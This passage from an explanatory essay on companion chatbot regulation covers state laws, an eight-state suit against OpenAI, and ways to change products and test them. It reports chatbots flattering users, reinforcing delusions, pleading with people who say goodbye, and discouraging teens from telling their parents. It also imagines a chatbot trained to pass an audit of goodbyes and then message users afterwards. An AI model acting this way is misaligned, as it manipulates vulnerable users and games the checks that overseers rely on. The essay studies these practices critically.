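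The duty is less demanding of the operator in case D. The operator may send the crisis number partly out of fear of a lawsuit, if the number is also likely to help, but it could not end the conversation there simply to limit its legal exposure. Under a similar rule in OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a model should never "change or quit the conversation" when a user talks about mental health. A company that followed that rule too literally might keep a tired person talking when she would be better off sleeping. An operator that sends the number to everyone who complains about a boss may be loyal but careless, so the law would need a duty of care to deal with such badly chosen triggers.

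### What the statutes reach

No American state has yet used its companion-chatbot law to impose a full duty of loyalty on chatbot operators. California and New York have focused on warnings and crisis messages.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. Besides the crisis protocol that case D illustrates, the law requires operators to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might be misled. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. An earlier version of the bill would have required reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates", but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. The law therefore regulates what the chatbot tells people in certain situations but still allows operators to profit from keeping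 them on the chatbot.

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind users of all ages at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The law's definition of a companion covers systems that simulate a continuing relationship by remembering earlier conversations, keeping up a dialogue about personal matters, and asking emotional questions that the user did not prompt. "Are you sleeping any better?" is a question of that kind. The legislators thus treated unprompted concern as one mark of a product that needs regulating, but they did not restrict the concern itself.

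Utah's HB 452 (2025) deals more directly with commercial interests. It applies to chatbots that offer something resembling therapy. Operators must label any product advertisement in a conversation and disclose any sponsor, and they may not use what someone types to choose which products to advertise to her. These rules cover much of the sponsored half of case C, if the chatbot counts as a mental-health chatbot. But the law lets an operator use her messages to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself, so the chatbot could still respond to her sleeplessness by offering a more expensive plan.

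The boldest text is a set of draft rules for humanlike AI services that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025. The rules would forbid providers from making dependence, or the replacement of human company, a design goal. They would also require providers of emotional companionship to give users an easy way to leave and not obstruct them when they do. This exit requirement would directly cover the plea in case B, and the ban on certain design goals would cover the decisions behind it. Violations of that ban would be hard to prove, because a company that selects chatbot versions by how often users return can truthfully say that dependence was never its goal.

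| Rule | What it does about the company's interest | Main means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Nothing directly; it regulates warnings, reminders and crisis messages | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| New York, companion law | Nothing directly; it regulates reminders and crisis messages | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
| Utah, HB 452 | Limits advertising, with an exception for the chatbot itself | The state can fine up to $2,500 per violation |
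| China, 2025 draft | Forbids dependence as a design goal | Government regulators |

To deter exploitation, a penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the operator's gain, given the chance of being caught. In the earlier example, an operator gained $6 on average from exploiting an isolated user, so a $2,500 fine would deter it only if regulators caught more than about one case in 400. They might well catch fewer if they read no private conversations.

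### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They relied on general consumer-protection laws, which forbid businesses from deceiving customers or treating them unfairly. They could not use any of the companion laws above.

The states' central allegation closely resembles Balkin's example of the con man. They argue that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and then abused that trust, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The alleged abuse includes reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violent attacks. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) adds the allegation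 that OpenAI designed the chatbot to simulate human compassion, which encouraged people to trust it and spend more time with it. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the prosecutors describe this as a reckless pursuit of profit.

Levy (2026) reports some of the states' separate claims in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT pretends to be compassionate while preying on the vulnerable. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities. If this is true, ChatGPT sometimes does the opposite of the chatbot in case A, which sends the woman to a friend.

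OpenAI replies that it has built protections for young people, including parental controls and break reminders, and that it consults outside experts. It concedes that "no system can be perfect" and says it wants policies that apply to the whole industry. According to the company, nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, building skills or getting things done, and teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it. These figures are evidence against the view that ChatGPT is mainly a companion for young people. They are not enough to rebut the charge about vulnerable users, since an average that low could still include a few people who talk to it for hours.

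The states still have to prove these allegations. It is easier to show that ChatGPT gave some people terrible advice than to show that OpenAI made it sound compassionate to hold their attention. The employees' accounts of April 2025 would help show that return visits influenced a release. They would be less helpful in proving intent, because the employees also say that colleagues objected to the flattery and that the company withdrew the update within days.

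The lawsuits may still affect OpenAI's incentives more than the statutes do. The states want damages, civil penalties, and court orders that would make OpenAI change how ChatGPT works. Plaintiffs in such cases can usually demand internal documents, which might include tests and release decisions that outsiders cannot otherwise see. A large settlement can also outweigh the revenue from a great many subscription renewals. Levy reports that Meta agreed in August to pay $18 billion and strengthen its protections for children in a settlement with nearly every state.

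### The case against regulating

Some objections concern freedom of speech, because a rule on what a chatbot may write to a lonely adult restricts words, and American courts are suspicious of such rules. The law on chatbot output is unsettled. In May 2025, early in the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a Character.AI chatbot's output as protected speech, and the case settled before a higher court could consider the question. Balkin designed his theory partly to meet this objection, since the law already limits what professionals may say to their clients. Rules on pricing, advertising or training signals are probably legally safer than rules on tone, because they regulate how the company does business.

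Regulation can also take away something people value. On the day he signed SB 243, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept from minors any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared it might amount to a total ban. No company can promise that a language model will never say something harmful, so a cautious one would withdraw the product. A similar rule for adults would take the chatbot away from the students who credited Replika with stopping their suicidal thoughts, as well as from people whom it made more dependent.

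The evidence of harm is also weaker than the lawsuits suggest. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, using a warmer chatbot for a month made no measurable difference to people's emotional health. A legislator could fairly conclude that expressed concern in general does not need a law, and that adults may decide for themselves whom or what to talk to. This is a good argument against banning warmth, but it applies much less to a ban on pleading with people who have said goodbye, because they have already decided to end the conversation.

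Rules about how chatbots express concern hurt competition, because a large developer can afford lawyers, classifiers and compliance with fifty sets of state rules, while a small operator with a kinder product may not be able to. Badly drafted duties also lead chatbots to express concern that mainly protects the company. Legislators can reduce both problems by prohibiting a few specific practices and otherwise letting companies choose their chatbots' wording.

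### Changing the product

An operator could start by excluding all engagement signals in emotional conversations from training. When a user sounded distressed, the company would not reward the model for a thumbs-up, a longer chat or the user's return the next day. It would also exclude that user from the metrics it used to compare versions of the model. Training would then not directly reward the model for using expressions of concern to keep distressed users chatting.

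With this separation, the company would lose useful information, since a thumbs-down from someone in distress may be the only sign that a reply was cold or dangerous. The company could keep the complaints and drop the praise, or ask people a week later whether the conversation had helped. The separation would also be incomplete, because a classifier would miss some emotional chats, and a habit the model learned from cheerful users could carry over to its replies to desperate ones. Warmth learned from example replies would remain. Outsiders could not confirm any of this without access to the training process.

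Selling is easier to separate from concern. An operator could stop advertisements, upgrade offers and in-app purchases as soon as a conversation turned to someone's distress, and keep them off for the rest of the night. OpenAI already keeps advertisements away from conversations about mental health. A complete rule would also cover the banner that invites a free user to upgrade when she reaches her message limit, so the operator would have to let her continue for free. Some people would soon learn that they could get free messages by sounding distressed. The rule could also block offers of a paid service that would help, so it would need an exception like Utah's, which lets a chatbot recommend a licensed therapist. The company could still sell to her the next day.

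Regulators could also require companies to publish how their chatbots respond to goodbyes. De Freitas and his co-authors have shown how to run such a test, and it is cheap. If a chatbot gets through n goodbyes without a single plea, its true rate of pleading is very probably below this figure:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / n

Three thousand test goodbyes without a plea to stay would therefore put the rate of pleas below 0.1%. At that rate, an app whose users say goodbye a million times a day could still send up to 1,000 pleas a day, so a popular product needs a larger test than one with few users. The test should also include simulated users with months of history and a chatbot that remembers them, because a goodbye after four exchanges of small talk reveals little about how the chatbot treats someone attached to it.

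A company that knows the test can train its chatbot to pass it. The chatbot might let users leave without protest, then send "I've been thinking about you" an hour later. Testers would have to keep changing the wording and monitor what the chatbot sends the simulated user for days afterwards, including notifications. They would also need a rule for distinguishing a plea to stay from a legitimate question, since "Before you go, are you safe tonight?" resembles a curiosity hook but may be the most important thing the chatbot says.

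Conversations with a chatbot don't reveal every decision behind it, so someone has to inspect the company's internal records. An auditor could check which measures the company used to decide on a release, whether anyone objected, and what bonuses depended on. Companies will resist, with some reason, because those records contain trade secrets and users' private conversations. If the company picks and pays the auditor, the auditor has a conflict of interest. A regulator could choose the auditor and charge the company a fee, but the regulator would need staff who understood the training process well enough to know what to ask for.
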